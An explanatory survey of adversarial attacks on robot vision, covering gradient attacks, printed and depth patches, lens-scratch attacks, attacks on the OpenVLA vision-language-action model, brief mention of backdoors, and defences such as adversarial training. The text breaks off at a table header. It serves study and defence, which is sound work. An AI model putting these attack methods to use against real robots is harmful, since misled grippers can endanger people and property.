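# Adversarial perturbations against object recognition in robot manipulation, and generative defences

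## How does a robot recognise an object before grasping it, and what counts as an attack?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input, computed to make the model fail. In the best-known examples, pixel changes too slight for a person to notice cause an image classifier to assign a photograph to the wrong class. Robots that handle objects use similar networks to identify and locate them, so such an error can make a gripper close on the wrong object or on nothing. Researchers have proposed several defences that use generative models, which describe how an image or a depth measurement arises. Some check guesses about the scene against the sensor data. Others classify the image with a generative model, or use one to clean the image before the robot's own network processes it.

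### From camera image to arm movement

In *Robust Object Estimation using Generative-Discriminative Inference for Secure Robotics Applications*, Liu, Costantini and colleagues (2018) gave a robot the task of picking up a drinks can from a cluttered table and putting it on a tray. They split the task into detection, pose estimation and motion. The robot starts from an RGB-D image, which is a colour image with a depth measurement for each pixel. Each pixel's depth and position in the image determine a point in space, and these points form a point cloud.

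The detector is the network that names each object in the image, draws a bounding box around it and assigns a confidence score. The baseline system of Liu and colleagues uses only the colour image for this step. Its detector is Faster R-CNN, a common model that proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each region. In the robot trials, the software kept only boxes with a confidence above 0.5.

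Next the robot needs the can's pose, which is its position and orientation in space, given by six numbers. The baseline cuts out the points that fall inside the box and fits a stored 3D model of the can to them, using an algorithm called Iterative Closest Point (ICP). ICP starts by placing the model at the centre of these points. It then pairs points on the model with measured points, computes the rotation and shift that bring the pairs closer together, and repeats these steps until the remaining distance is small enough.

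Choosing a grasp can then be fairly simple. An engineer can define good gripper positions relative to the can's 3D model in advance, and the pose determines where those positions are on the table. A motion planner computes a sequence of arm configurations that carries the gripper to the can and the can to the tray, and a low-level controller drives the motors. The attempt succeeds if the can ends up close enough to its intended position. The acceptable pose error depends on the gripper and the object. *DenseFusion* (2019), a paper on pose estimation, uses 2 cm as the limit for most grippers, while *GRIP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) allows 4 cm for its own robot and a set of household objects.

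Information in this pipeline flows one way, from the detector to ICP, so if the detector draws no box around the can, ICP has no points to fit, however good the depth data are.

Not every system has all of these steps. The review *Vision-based Robotic Grasping From Object Localization, Object Pose Estimation to Grasp Estimation* (2019) lists many methods that find the object and its pose jointly, and others that predict a grasp from the image without finding either. Networks that predict grasps directly work well on unfamiliar objects but don't identify them. Xie, Li and colleagues warn in *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* (2026) that such a network may give a high grasp score to a human hand.

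*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) contrasts the modular pipeline with vision-language-action (VLA) policies, in which one model takes the camera image and a written instruction ("pick up the can") and directly outputs robot movements. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked one such open model, OpenVLA, in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. OpenVLA outputs seven numbers for each step of movement: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for whether it is open or closed. The model never outputs a label, a box or a pose, so an engineer has no intermediate result to inspect. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, a current VLA model, can control machines from tabletop arms to full humanoids, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all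 shapes*.

### Discriminative and generative models

The detector in the can example is a discriminative model: it maps an input straight to a label, pose or score. In the notation of probability it learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given image $x$. A generative model for the same job learns $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the image given the label, and obtains the label through Bayes' rule:

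$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the prior, the probability of the label before taking the data into account, $p(x \mid y)$ is the likelihood, and the left side is the posterior.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a region of the table holds either a can or a mug. The light is poor, and a colour-based detector favours the mug, so the prior is 0.8 for the mug and 0.2 for the can. The depth camera, which is less affected by the light, measures a smooth cylinder with no handle. A can would produce such data with probability 0.6, and a mug with probability 0.05, since its handle would have to face away from the camera. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the can and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the mug. Dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives posteriors of 0.75 for the can and 0.25 for the mug, so the can is now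 more likely.

If the detector's threshold had removed the can from consideration, the can's prior would be zero, and no depth measurement could raise its posterior above zero. This is why GRIP and the SAND filter, two systems from Brown University and the University of Michigan, keep the detector's low-confidence proposals. Generative inference (proposing causes of an observation, predicting what each would look like, and keeping those that match the data) also depends on accurate data. If someone tampers with the depth data so that the likelihood for the can falls to 0.01, the can's posterior drops to about 0.05.

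A generative classifier also needs more computation. According to *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025), it has to compute a likelihood for every possible class, so the work grows in proportion to the number of classes. A robot that compares poses as well as labels has far more hypotheses to evaluate.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, give a reason to expect generative models to be more robust. They argue that a discriminative classifier can do well in training by relying on a few features that happen to go with the label, such as the background, whereas a generative classifier has to model the whole input. Their experiments support this for shifts in the data. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 79.4% for the generative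 classifier and 32.2% for a conventionally trained discriminative one. But these tests did not include attacks, and Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that robustness to attacks does not carry over to shifts in the data. I would be wary of assuming that robustness to shifts carries over to attacks.

### What an attacker can change, know and want

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without a threat model, a claim that a system is "robust" is hard to test.

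An attacker who has broken into the robot's software can change pixels directly. Researchers usually limit such an attacker with a norm bound. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one, the most common bound is

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

which means that no single pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$. With colour values from 0 to 255 and an $\epsilon$ of 8, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. That is a small change, but the attacker may make one like it to all 921,600 colour values of a 640 × 480 image at once, and choose the direction of each. Carlini and colleagues concede that bounds of this kind match real threats poorly. They defend them as a minimum standard: a model that fails under a small bounded change will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too, while a model that passes may still fail elsewhere.

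Most people who come near a robot can't edit its camera feed, but they can alter what the camera sees. Liu and colleagues consider this the more likely threat in manipulation. An attacker can use an adversarial patch, a visible, confined pattern optimised to mislead a model, and either insert it into the image or print it and put it in the scene. The attacker may use any colours within the patch but may not change anything outside it. The patch can go on the object's surface or elsewhere on the table. An attacker can also change the object's shape. *AdvGrasp* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one that attacked OpenVLA) deforms objects so that they are harder to lift and less stable in the gripper, which attacks the physics of the grasp as much as recognition.

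The depth reading deserves separate attention, because a pipeline that checks colour against depth gains little if both are wrong. A flat printed sticker barely changes the measured depth. Partly for this reason, patches designed for colour alone have limited effect on grasping networks that take RGB-D input, and Xie and colleagues therefore optimised a pair of patches, one for the colour channels and one for the depth channel. (Their purpose was benign. They wanted to manipulate grasp scores so as to keep the gripper away from people's hands.)

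Physical attacks can also distort depth measurements. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) made small scratches in a camera's lens cover, which produce a streak in the image only when a bright, compact light source is in view. When they scratched the cover of only one lens of a commercial stereo camera, the camera measured a surface 21 m away as about 2 m away in the affected region. These are driving distances, and as far as I can tell, no one has tested whether a scratch could mislead a depth camera looking down at a table from a metre away.

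Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and gradients, which measure how each input value affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and may have to rely on the model's answers or on a substitute model. The lens attack falls between the two, because He and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the camera's approximate settings and the family of model it feeds, and can query a stand-in. Carlini and colleagues insist on testing defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence and aimed at the whole defended system. They regard withstanding an attacker who doesn't know about the defence as a bare minimum that shows very little.

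*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the standard definitions of an attacker's goals. Here $C(x)$ is the label a classifier assigns to an image $x$, and $y$ is the correct label. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for an altered image $x^{adv}$ that receives any wrong label, so $C(x^{adv}) \neq y$. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label $y^*$ beforehand and needs $C(x^{adv}) = y^*$. In the can example, an untargeted attack succeeds if the detector misses the can, while a targeted one might require the detector to label a bottle of bleach as the can. With a robot, the goal can also be to alter its movement, such as making the arm drift in a chosen direction.

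The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds attacks that begin before deployment, when someone poisons the training data or implants a backdoor that a later trigger activates. It also notes that success rates are not directly comparable across different threat models or goals. For example, a 90% success rate at triggering a backdoor and a 90% drop in completed tasks caused by an adversarial patch measure different risks.

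### Optimised perturbations and adverse conditions

Robotics papers have used "adversarial" both for inputs computed to make a model fail and for conditions that are merely hard. The difference matters a great deal when judging defences.

The patches that Wang and colleagues used against OpenVLA are optimised perturbations. As a control, they also tested a patch of random noise. Averaged over four sets of simulated tasks, the robot failed 23.5% of the time with no patch, 28.3% with the noise patch, and 100% with the most effective optimised patches. Nearly all of the harm therefore came from the optimisation rather than from the presence of a patch.

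Liu and colleagues tested their robot in scenes where they dimmed the lights, hid part of the can behind other objects, or wrapped it in a brown cover. These adverse conditions make recognition harder, but nobody ran the detector to search for the shade of brown that would confuse it most. The paper describes the scenes as mimicking attacks. The "adversarial YCB dataset" of Chen and colleagues is similar, with frames taken in the dark, under a single flashlight, and with objects stacked at random. *Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping* (2018) applies the word "adversarial" to shape as well. It tests a gripper on 3D-printed objects "with adversarial geometry", meaning complex shapes with many surfaces that are difficult or impossible to grasp.

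An adversarial perturbation is one optimised to change a model's output. Switching off the lights can be sabotage, but it is not optimised in this way. The lens scratches look like ordinary wear, but they count because He and colleagues searched for scratch patterns that would shift a model's depth estimate.

Performance in adverse conditions is weak evidence of performance under attack, as a simple calculation by Carlini and colleagues shows. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker searches for that input deliberately. A robot could work in forty dark and cluttered scenes and still have a failure that an optimiser finds in minutes. Robustness to attack is also weak evidence of performance in adverse conditions. Turning off the lights changes most pixels by far more than the usual $\epsilon$,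 so a model that withstands every perturbation within that bound may still fail to recognise the can in the dark.

### Measures and test sets

Each part of the pipeline has its own measure, and for detectors it is usually mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, exceeds 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold tends to raise recall and reduce precision. Average precision summarises that trade-off for one class of object, and mAP is the mean over all classes.

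For pose, most papers use ADD, the average distance between an object's points under the true pose and the same points under the estimated pose. With true rotation and translation $R, T$, estimates $\tilde R, \tilde T$, and $m$ points $x$ on the object's 3D model $M$, *PoseCNN* (2017) writes it as

$$\text{ADD} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \in M} \lVert (Rx+T) - (\tilde R x + \tilde T)\rVert .$$

ADD penalises rotations that leave a symmetric object looking the same, such as turning a plain bowl about its vertical axis. ADD-S avoids this by measuring the distance from each point to the closest point of the object in the other pose. On the bowl, PoseCNN working from colour images scored 6.5 out of 100 with ADD and 69.7 with ADD-S. The ADD-S distance is never larger than the ADD distance for the same estimate, so a paper that applies ADD-S to every object will report better numbers than one that uses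 it only for symmetric objects. Some papers, such as *RDPN6D* (2024), write ADD(-S) when they use ADD-S for symmetric objects and ADD for the rest.

A pose counts as correct if its error, measured by one of these distances, is below a cut-off. One convention is to set the cut-off at 10% of the object's diameter. Another is to vary it from zero to some maximum, plot the share of correct poses at each value, and report the area under this accuracy-threshold curve, scaled so that a perfect score is 1 (or 100). The maximum differs between papers. PoseCNN uses 10 cm and Chen and colleagues use 4 cm, so a system whose error was always 3 cm would score 0.70 with the 10 cm maximum and 0.25 with the 4 cm maximum.

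A good score at one stage doesn't guarantee a good one at the next. In the baseline of Liu and colleagues, replacing one detection network with another raised mAP from 0.885 to 0.926, but pose accuracy stayed at about 0.70. A robot's user cares about the task success rate, the share of rollouts (complete attempts at a task) in which the robot does what it was supposed to. Papers on attacks often report the failure rate instead. They should always also report the failure rate without an attack, which for OpenVLA was already 46.3% on the longest tasks.

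Two test sets are common in this literature. The first is the YCB objects, a standard set of household items for grasping research. The YCB-Video dataset, released with PoseCNN, shows 21 of them in 92 videos, with the true pose marked in each of 133,827 frames. The second is *LIBERO* (2023), which provides suites of simulated manipulation tasks. Three suites vary the spatial layout, the objects or the goal, and another has longer tasks that mix all three. Wang and colleagues ran each of 10 tasks per suite 50 times, for 500 rollouts per suite, and counted a rollout as a failure if the robot ran out of time.

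## How can a slight change to an image make a robot misidentify an object?

Changing one colour value in an image by a single level out of 255 is invisible and has almost no effect on a classifier. Many such changes together can mislead the classifier if their effects add up. The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a classifier that computes a weighted sum.

### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a classifier gives an image the score

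$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b,$$

where the $x_i$ are the image's colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the $w_i$ are weights and $b$ is a constant. A positive score means "can" and a negative one means "mug". An attacker who wants the can to pass for a mug may move each value by at most $\epsilon$. The best choice is to lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one, each by the full $\epsilon$. The score then falls by

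$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight.

A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels, the size of the LIBERO robot frames used in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026), has 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 1/255, the score falls by 49,152 × 0.01 / 255, or about 1.93. A can that scored 1.5 now scores −0.43, so the classifier labels it "mug".

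If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift in the score is $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, about 0.009. Only about one random pattern in 3.5 million would lower the score by at least five times that amount. The aligned change shifts the score $\sqrt{n}$ times as much as a typical random one, here about 222 times, although both alter every value by exactly one level. A recogniser can therefore tolerate a noisy camera and still fail under an optimised change that is smaller than the noise.

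The figure of 1.93 depends on the assumed weights. If the weights shrink as the image gets larger, so that the sum of their squares stays constant, the aligned shift grows with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. In both cases, the aligned shift is $\sqrt{n}$ times the random shift.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that neural networks are vulnerable to slight changes in an image mainly because they behave too much like weighted sums. The paper attributes this partly to engineers choosing components that make training easy. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

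### Finding the right directions in a deep network

For a deep network, the directions come from a gradient, because there is no single list of weights to read them from. Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ for an image $x$ gets further from the correct label $y$. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. The same computation also gives the gradient with respect to the image, which measures how much a small change in each colour value would raise the loss.

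The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the network as linear around the original image and takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a step of 0.25 caused a small network to misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits.

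Taking only one step is a crude way to attack a large network. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives error rates of around 63–69% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, for steps from 2 to 32 levels. Making the step sixteen times larger changed the error rate by only a few points, probably because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to how the network responds to images far from it.

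Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is a projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. If a colour value started at 120 and $\epsilon$ is 8 levels, a step might take it to 130, and the projection would move it back to 128. To aim for a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and takes steps that decrease it instead of increasing it.

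Both methods need the network's gradients. A black-box attacker, who can't access them, can use a substitute model's gradients instead, because different networks often make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues computed one-step attacks on a network that had been trained on such attacks, and a conventionally trained network misclassified 40.9% of the resulting images.

### How far the linear argument goes

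The success of a one-step attack supports the linear argument, since the attack would work badly if the gradient didn't predict how the score changes a short distance from the image. If random changes barely move the score, training on them should do little to help a network resist changes aligned with the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues found this when they trained networks on images with random noise. A network trained with random changes of $\pm\epsilon$ still misclassified 86.2% of one-step adversarial images.

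A more direct test counts against the strict form of the linear argument. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that within a small region of possible images the output is an exact weighted sum, and the weights change at the region's border. If the linear argument were literally true, an image and its attacked version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed these regions along straight lines from an image. It found that the two images lie in different regions, and that the line towards the attacked image crosses significantly more borders than a line in a random direction. It concluded that this falsifies the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation.

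That conclusion seems a little strong. The number of borders does not measure how much the weights change at each one, so a network could cross many borders while its slope stays nearly the same. The linear argument still explains why many invisible changes can combine into a large effect and why random noise rarely does, but not why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit. Image size can't fully explain this, because networks trained to resist attacks take just as many input values and resist far better. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves note that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can represent a function that stays constant around each training image. Ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function.

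### The iCub humanoid

Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) describe their study, *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, as the first to show that a slight change to an image can make robot vision based on deep learning misidentify an object. They attacked the recognition system of iCub, a humanoid research robot that learns to recognise objects from a human teacher, who shows it an object, names it and corrects the robot's mistakes.

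The system has two parts, because retraining a deep network after every correction would need more computing power than the robot has. A fixed network, trained in advance on ImageNet, turns a cropped 128 × 128 image of the object into 4,096 numbers, called deep features. A much simpler classifier then uses these features to compute a score $f_k$ for each known class $k$, and labels the object with the highest-scoring class. Only this classifier changes when the teacher gives feedback.

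The attack uses the difference between one class's score and that of its best rival:

$$\Omega(x) = f_k(x) - \max_{l \neq k} f_l(x).$$

Suppose the object is a detergent, and the scores are 1.2 for detergent, 0.3 for cup and −0.5 for plate. In the untargeted attack defined earlier, which Melis and colleagues call error-generic, $k$ is the true class. $\Omega$ starts at 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, and the attacker lowers it until another class wins. In a targeted, or error-specific, attack, $k$ is the class the attacker wants. If that is the cup, $\Omega$ starts at 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9, and the attacker raises it above zero.

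The algorithm is a form of projected gradient descent. It multiplies the gradient of the classifier with respect to the features by the gradient of the features with respect to the pixels, takes a step, and projects the result back into the permitted set. It limits the overall distance between the two images,

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} \le d_{\max},$$

instead of the change to each value. It also doesn't stop at the first wrong answer, as many attacks of the time did, but continues until $\Omega$ stops improving. The resulting errors are ones in which the classifier has high confidence. An optional constraint confines the changes to chosen pixels.

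The images came from iCubWorld28, a dataset of 28 objects, four of each of seven types, such as cups and plates. The robot's cameras recorded about 20,000 images on four days. Telling one cup from another is hard for iCub even without an attack, so Melis and colleagues also used a set of seven objects, one of each type. They attacked the first 100 images of each class. Accuracy fell on both sets, and for both kinds of attack, as they allowed larger changes. In one case, the classifier labelled an image of a laundry detergent as a particular cup after a change that a person could barely notice. They repeated this attack by changing only the pixels of the detergent's label, to simulate a sticker, and the change was then easier to see.

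To find the source of the weakness, Melis and colleagues made random and adversarial changes to each training image, both at a distance of exactly 10 from the original, and measured how far the deep features moved. Random changes moved them by 0.022 on average and adversarial ones by 2.386, about 108 times as far. The weakness therefore lies largely in the fixed network that computes the features, rather than in the classifier that uses them, which the teacher can correct.

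The measured ratio of 108 is compatible with the linear argument but does not confirm it, because a purely linear mapping from 49,152 values could produce any ratio up to 222. The change to the image is also very small. If the pixel values run from 0 to 255, as an example in the paper suggests, a distance of 10 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 0.05 of a level, and saving the picture as an ordinary image file would remove it. The measurement is therefore better evidence of the network's sensitivity than of a usable attack.

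### Rejecting images that look like nothing familiar

Melis and colleagues proposed a defence that changes only the simple classifier. With a linear classifier, moving the features far enough in the right direction can raise a score without limit, even in regions where the robot has never encountered an example. They replaced it with a support vector machine that uses a radial basis function kernel, whose score has the form

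$$f_k(z) = \sum_i a_i \exp\!\big(-\gamma \lVert z - z_i \rVert^2\big) + b_k.$$

Here $z$ holds the features of the new image and $z_i$ those of training image $i$. The coefficient $a_i$ is positive if that training image belongs to class $k$ and negative if it doesn't, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the image's influence fades with distance. Far from all the training images, every exponential is close to zero, so the score for class $k$ is close to the constant $b_k$. If $b_k$ is negative for every class, no class has a positive score there. The new rule accepts the highest-scoring class only if its score is above zero. Otherwise iCub treats the image as adversarial or as a new object, and can ask the teacher for a label.

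With this rule, accuracy under attack fell more slowly in most of the tests. For small changes it rose, apparently because slightly altered images lay far from all the training data and the system rejected them. Stricter thresholds, which made each class's classifier miss 5% more of its own objects, improved security further but also made the robot reject more unaltered images.

The defence fails once the attacker can make larger changes, because the altered detergent's features then lie among those of real cups. Measuring distance from the training data no longer detects the image. Redrawing the boundary between the classes wouldn't help either, because the classifier receives practically the same numbers for both objects. Melis and colleagues conclude that the deep network itself has to change, so that small differences between images produce small differences between features.

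The defence may also seem more effective against small perturbations than it is. $\Omega$ only compares the classes with one another and has no term for the rejection rule. If an error-generic attack lowered the detergent's score to −0.9 while the cup's was −0.2, $\Omega$ would be −0.7, a success by the attacker's measure, but iCub would reject the image. An adaptive attacker would also push the cup's score above zero. A rejection is enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the robot from working.

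Later detectors have undergone harder tests. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes attacks on OpenVLA by someone who knows how the detector works. When the attacker also had to preserve the image features that belong to the robot itself, the attack became about as weak as a patch of random noise. An attacker might be able to get around that check in another way.

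The iCub study is now mainly of historical interest because its feature network follows a 2012 design. Melis and colleagues edited images digitally and never printed the sticker, though they cite other work in which adversarial images still worked after being printed and re-photographed. They recorded only the predicted labels, so the study doesn't show what the robot's hands would have done.

### Are current image encoders still sensitive?

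Many robot systems still share iCub's basic arrangement, in which a large pretrained network, now usually called an encoder, produces image features and another part learns the robot's task. OpenVLA has two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which are both widely used outside robotics.

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked such encoders without using any information about the task. Their version of projected gradient descent changes the image so that its features point as far as possible from their original direction. One such image can cause errors in several applications that share the encoder. They also found that systems built on DINOv2 cope well with blurring, flipping and image compression but fail under optimised perturbations. Melis and colleagues had measured the same contrast between random and adversarial changes.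 *Robustness Tokens* (2025) also describes DINOv2 as "extremely vulnerable" to such attacks.

In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) altered images by changing each colour value by at most 3 levels out of 255, using 50 steps of projected gradient descent with full knowledge of the model. The accuracy of a DINOv2 classifier fell from 94.89% to zero. The average error of a depth estimator that used the same encoder rose from 0.55 to 6.41, which matters for any robot that infers distance from a colour image. In PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, an attack on the SigLIP encoder reduced accuracy on questions with a numerical answer from 72.69% to 50.29%, and a stronger attack reduced it to 32.44%.

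Perturbations this small can be fragile. A simple blur restored the DINOv2 classifier's accuracy to 88.60% when the attacker had not planned for it, but to only 69.72% when the attack was designed to survive such processing.

In *ADVLA*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenVLA's encoders in simulation and compared optimised changes with random noise under the same limit. This is the closest parallel to the iCub measurement for a robot. The table gives the share of failed rollouts, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. Without any change, 23.5% of rollouts failed, as in the patch experiments of Wang and colleagues.

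| Largest change per colour value | Random noise | Optimised change |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 24.25% | 39.15% |
| 4/255 | 25.15% | 90.70% |
| 8/255 | 23.93% | 100% |

Random noise made almost no difference at any of these sizes. The optimised attack was also cheap. At the 4/255 limit, six steps instead of four raised the failure rate from 90.70% to 100%, and each step took about 0.06 seconds on a data-centre processor. The comparison is looser than the one on iCub, because the two kinds of noise share a limit per value but not necessarily the same overall size. The attacker also has to know the encoders and compute a new perturbation for every camera frame, which means access to the robot's image feed. (Printed patches are a more practical threat to such policies.)

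Larger encoders are not necessarily safer. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) presents a defended system for spotting faulty products and tests it with three sizes of the DINOv2 encoder. Under attack, the smallest encoder, with 22 million parameters, scored 76.2 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The largest, with 304 million, scored 69.8. This was one task with one defence, so it is only weak evidence about encoders in robots.

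These studies show that a change of three or four levels still makes an undefended system fail almost completely. None of them repeats the iCub comparison of feature distances, so we can't tell from them whether encoders have become more or less sensitive by that measure.

### What adversarial training achieves

The best-tested remedy is the one that Melis and colleagues pointed towards, changing the deep network itself. In adversarial training, the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels:

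$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part is an attack, which searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss, averaged over the training images. The two alternate throughout training, so the attacks are updated as the network changes.

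In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits altered by their one-step attack, which reduced its error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Current work uses several steps and natural photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong ImageNet classifiers trained against three-step attacks. The best, a Swin-L network, correctly labels 79.7% of unaltered images and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, with changes of up to 4/255. That is far better than the near-zero scores of undefended models, but the attack still makes the classifier mislabel more than a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right.

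*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 such models with conventionally trained ones. The most robust model for CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes, scores 93.6% without an attack and 75.28% with changes of up to 8/255. The 30 ImageNet models average 73.12% without an attack and 46.69% with one. On unaltered images, they score on average 8.52 points below conventional models of the same design, so a robot using one would be less accurate even if it were never attacked.

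The protection also covers only the kind of change used in training. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images, each optimised to make two robust classifiers confidently choose different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the images matched the human answers about half the time, but the design guarantees that average, because when two models disagree on an image, exactly one of them agrees with each person. The results for 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images are more informative. These models agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. An attacker who isn't limited to tiny changes can therefore still find images that people and robust classifiers label differently.

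Adversarial training is harder to apply to a robot's encoder than to a classifier. Belousov and colleagues point out that SigLIP stays frozen inside PaliGemma, so changing it would mean retraining the whole model. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied the alternatives in a model that answers questions about images. The common shortcut is to retrain only the model's encoder, CLIP, and keep the new features close to the old ones so that the rest of the model still works. This gave limited protection. Starting with an encoder adversarially trained on a very large set of images and captions, then training the rest of the model around it, improved accuracy under strong attack by a further 11.7% on average. Adversarial training of a model with an ordinary CLIP encoder made the model perform worse, with or without an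 attack.

For robots, the evidence so far comes mostly from adversarial patches. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of OpenVLA whose encoder had been trained to resist patches, using a method from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). On LIBERO's longest tasks, with a patch in each of two camera views, the training raised the policy's success rate from 10% to 85.2%. The rate fell to 43.8% when the attacker optimised new patches against the retrained policy.

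## How does the error spread to the object's estimated position and the choice of grasp?

A robot can name an object correctly and still fail to pick it up, because the gripper has to reach a particular place and close in a particular direction. If $g$ is a gripper position that an engineer has defined relative to the centre of the object's 3D model, and $R$ and $T$ are the object's rotation and translation, the gripper should go to $Rg + T$. With an estimated pose $\tilde R, \tilde T$ it misses that point by

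$$(\tilde R - R)\,g + (\tilde T - T).$$

Errors in the object's estimated position and rotation both displace the gripper. The position error carries over in full, while the displacement from the rotation error grows with the distance between the grasp and the object's centre. If a jug's handle is 10 cm from its centre, a rotation error of 25° about the vertical axis puts the gripper 4.3 cm away from the handle, even when the estimated position of the centre is correct.

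The error a gripper can tolerate depends mostly on the free space between its fingers. A gripper that opens to 14 cm has 4 cm to spare on each side of a can 6 cm wide, so its fingers can still pass around the can when it is almost 4 cm from its estimated position. With an opening of 8 cm, the margin is only 1 cm. The 4 cm limit that Chen and colleagues set for GRIP's robot allows large rotation errors if it applies to an average distance such as ADD. A thin bottle 20 cm long could be about 47° away from its estimated direction before the average distance reached 4 cm.

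### An attack on pose estimation

In *Adversarial samples for deep monocular 6D object pose estimation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) attacked networks that compute an object's pose from a single colour image and a known 3D model. They describe their method, U6DA, as the first attack of this kind. Their three targets work in different ways. GDRNet outputs the pose directly. PVNet predicts where a few chosen points of the 3D model, called keypoints, appear in the image. CDPN predicts which point of the 3D model each pixel on the object shows. PVNet and CDPN then pass these matches between image and model to a geometric solver, which computes the pose.

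An attacker can't use ordinary gradient methods to trace an error in the pose back to the pixels, because some of the solver's steps have no gradient. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that all three networks have to locate the object in the image and find its outline, so a perturbation that disrupts this in one network might also disrupt it in others. As a stand-in, they trained a UNet, a common segmentation network, which marks an object's pixels. They computed the perturbations on the UNet alone and then gave the altered images to the pose estimators.

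The attack targets the UNet's attention map, an estimate of how much each part of the image contributes to the object's score. The map is a weighted sum of the network's internal feature maps $A^k$:

$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average gradient of the object's score with respect to feature map $k$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Zhang and colleagues took the map of the unaltered image and moved it by 110 to 160 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in images of 640 × 480 pixels. They then searched for an altered image whose own map, $M_{adv}$, resembled the shifted one, $M_{sh}$, by reducing

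$$L = \lVert M_{adv} - M_{sh} \rVert_1 .$$

The search took five gradient steps and changed each colour value by at most 16 levels out of 255, but three or four levels are enough against an image encoder when the attacker has its gradients.

The test images came from LINEMOD, a standard dataset with 13 objects. A pose counted as correct if its ADD error was below 10% of the object's diameter. The table gives the percentage of correct poses, averaged over the objects, for the three colour-only networks and for three others that also use depth.

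| Pose estimator | Input | Without attack | With U6DA |
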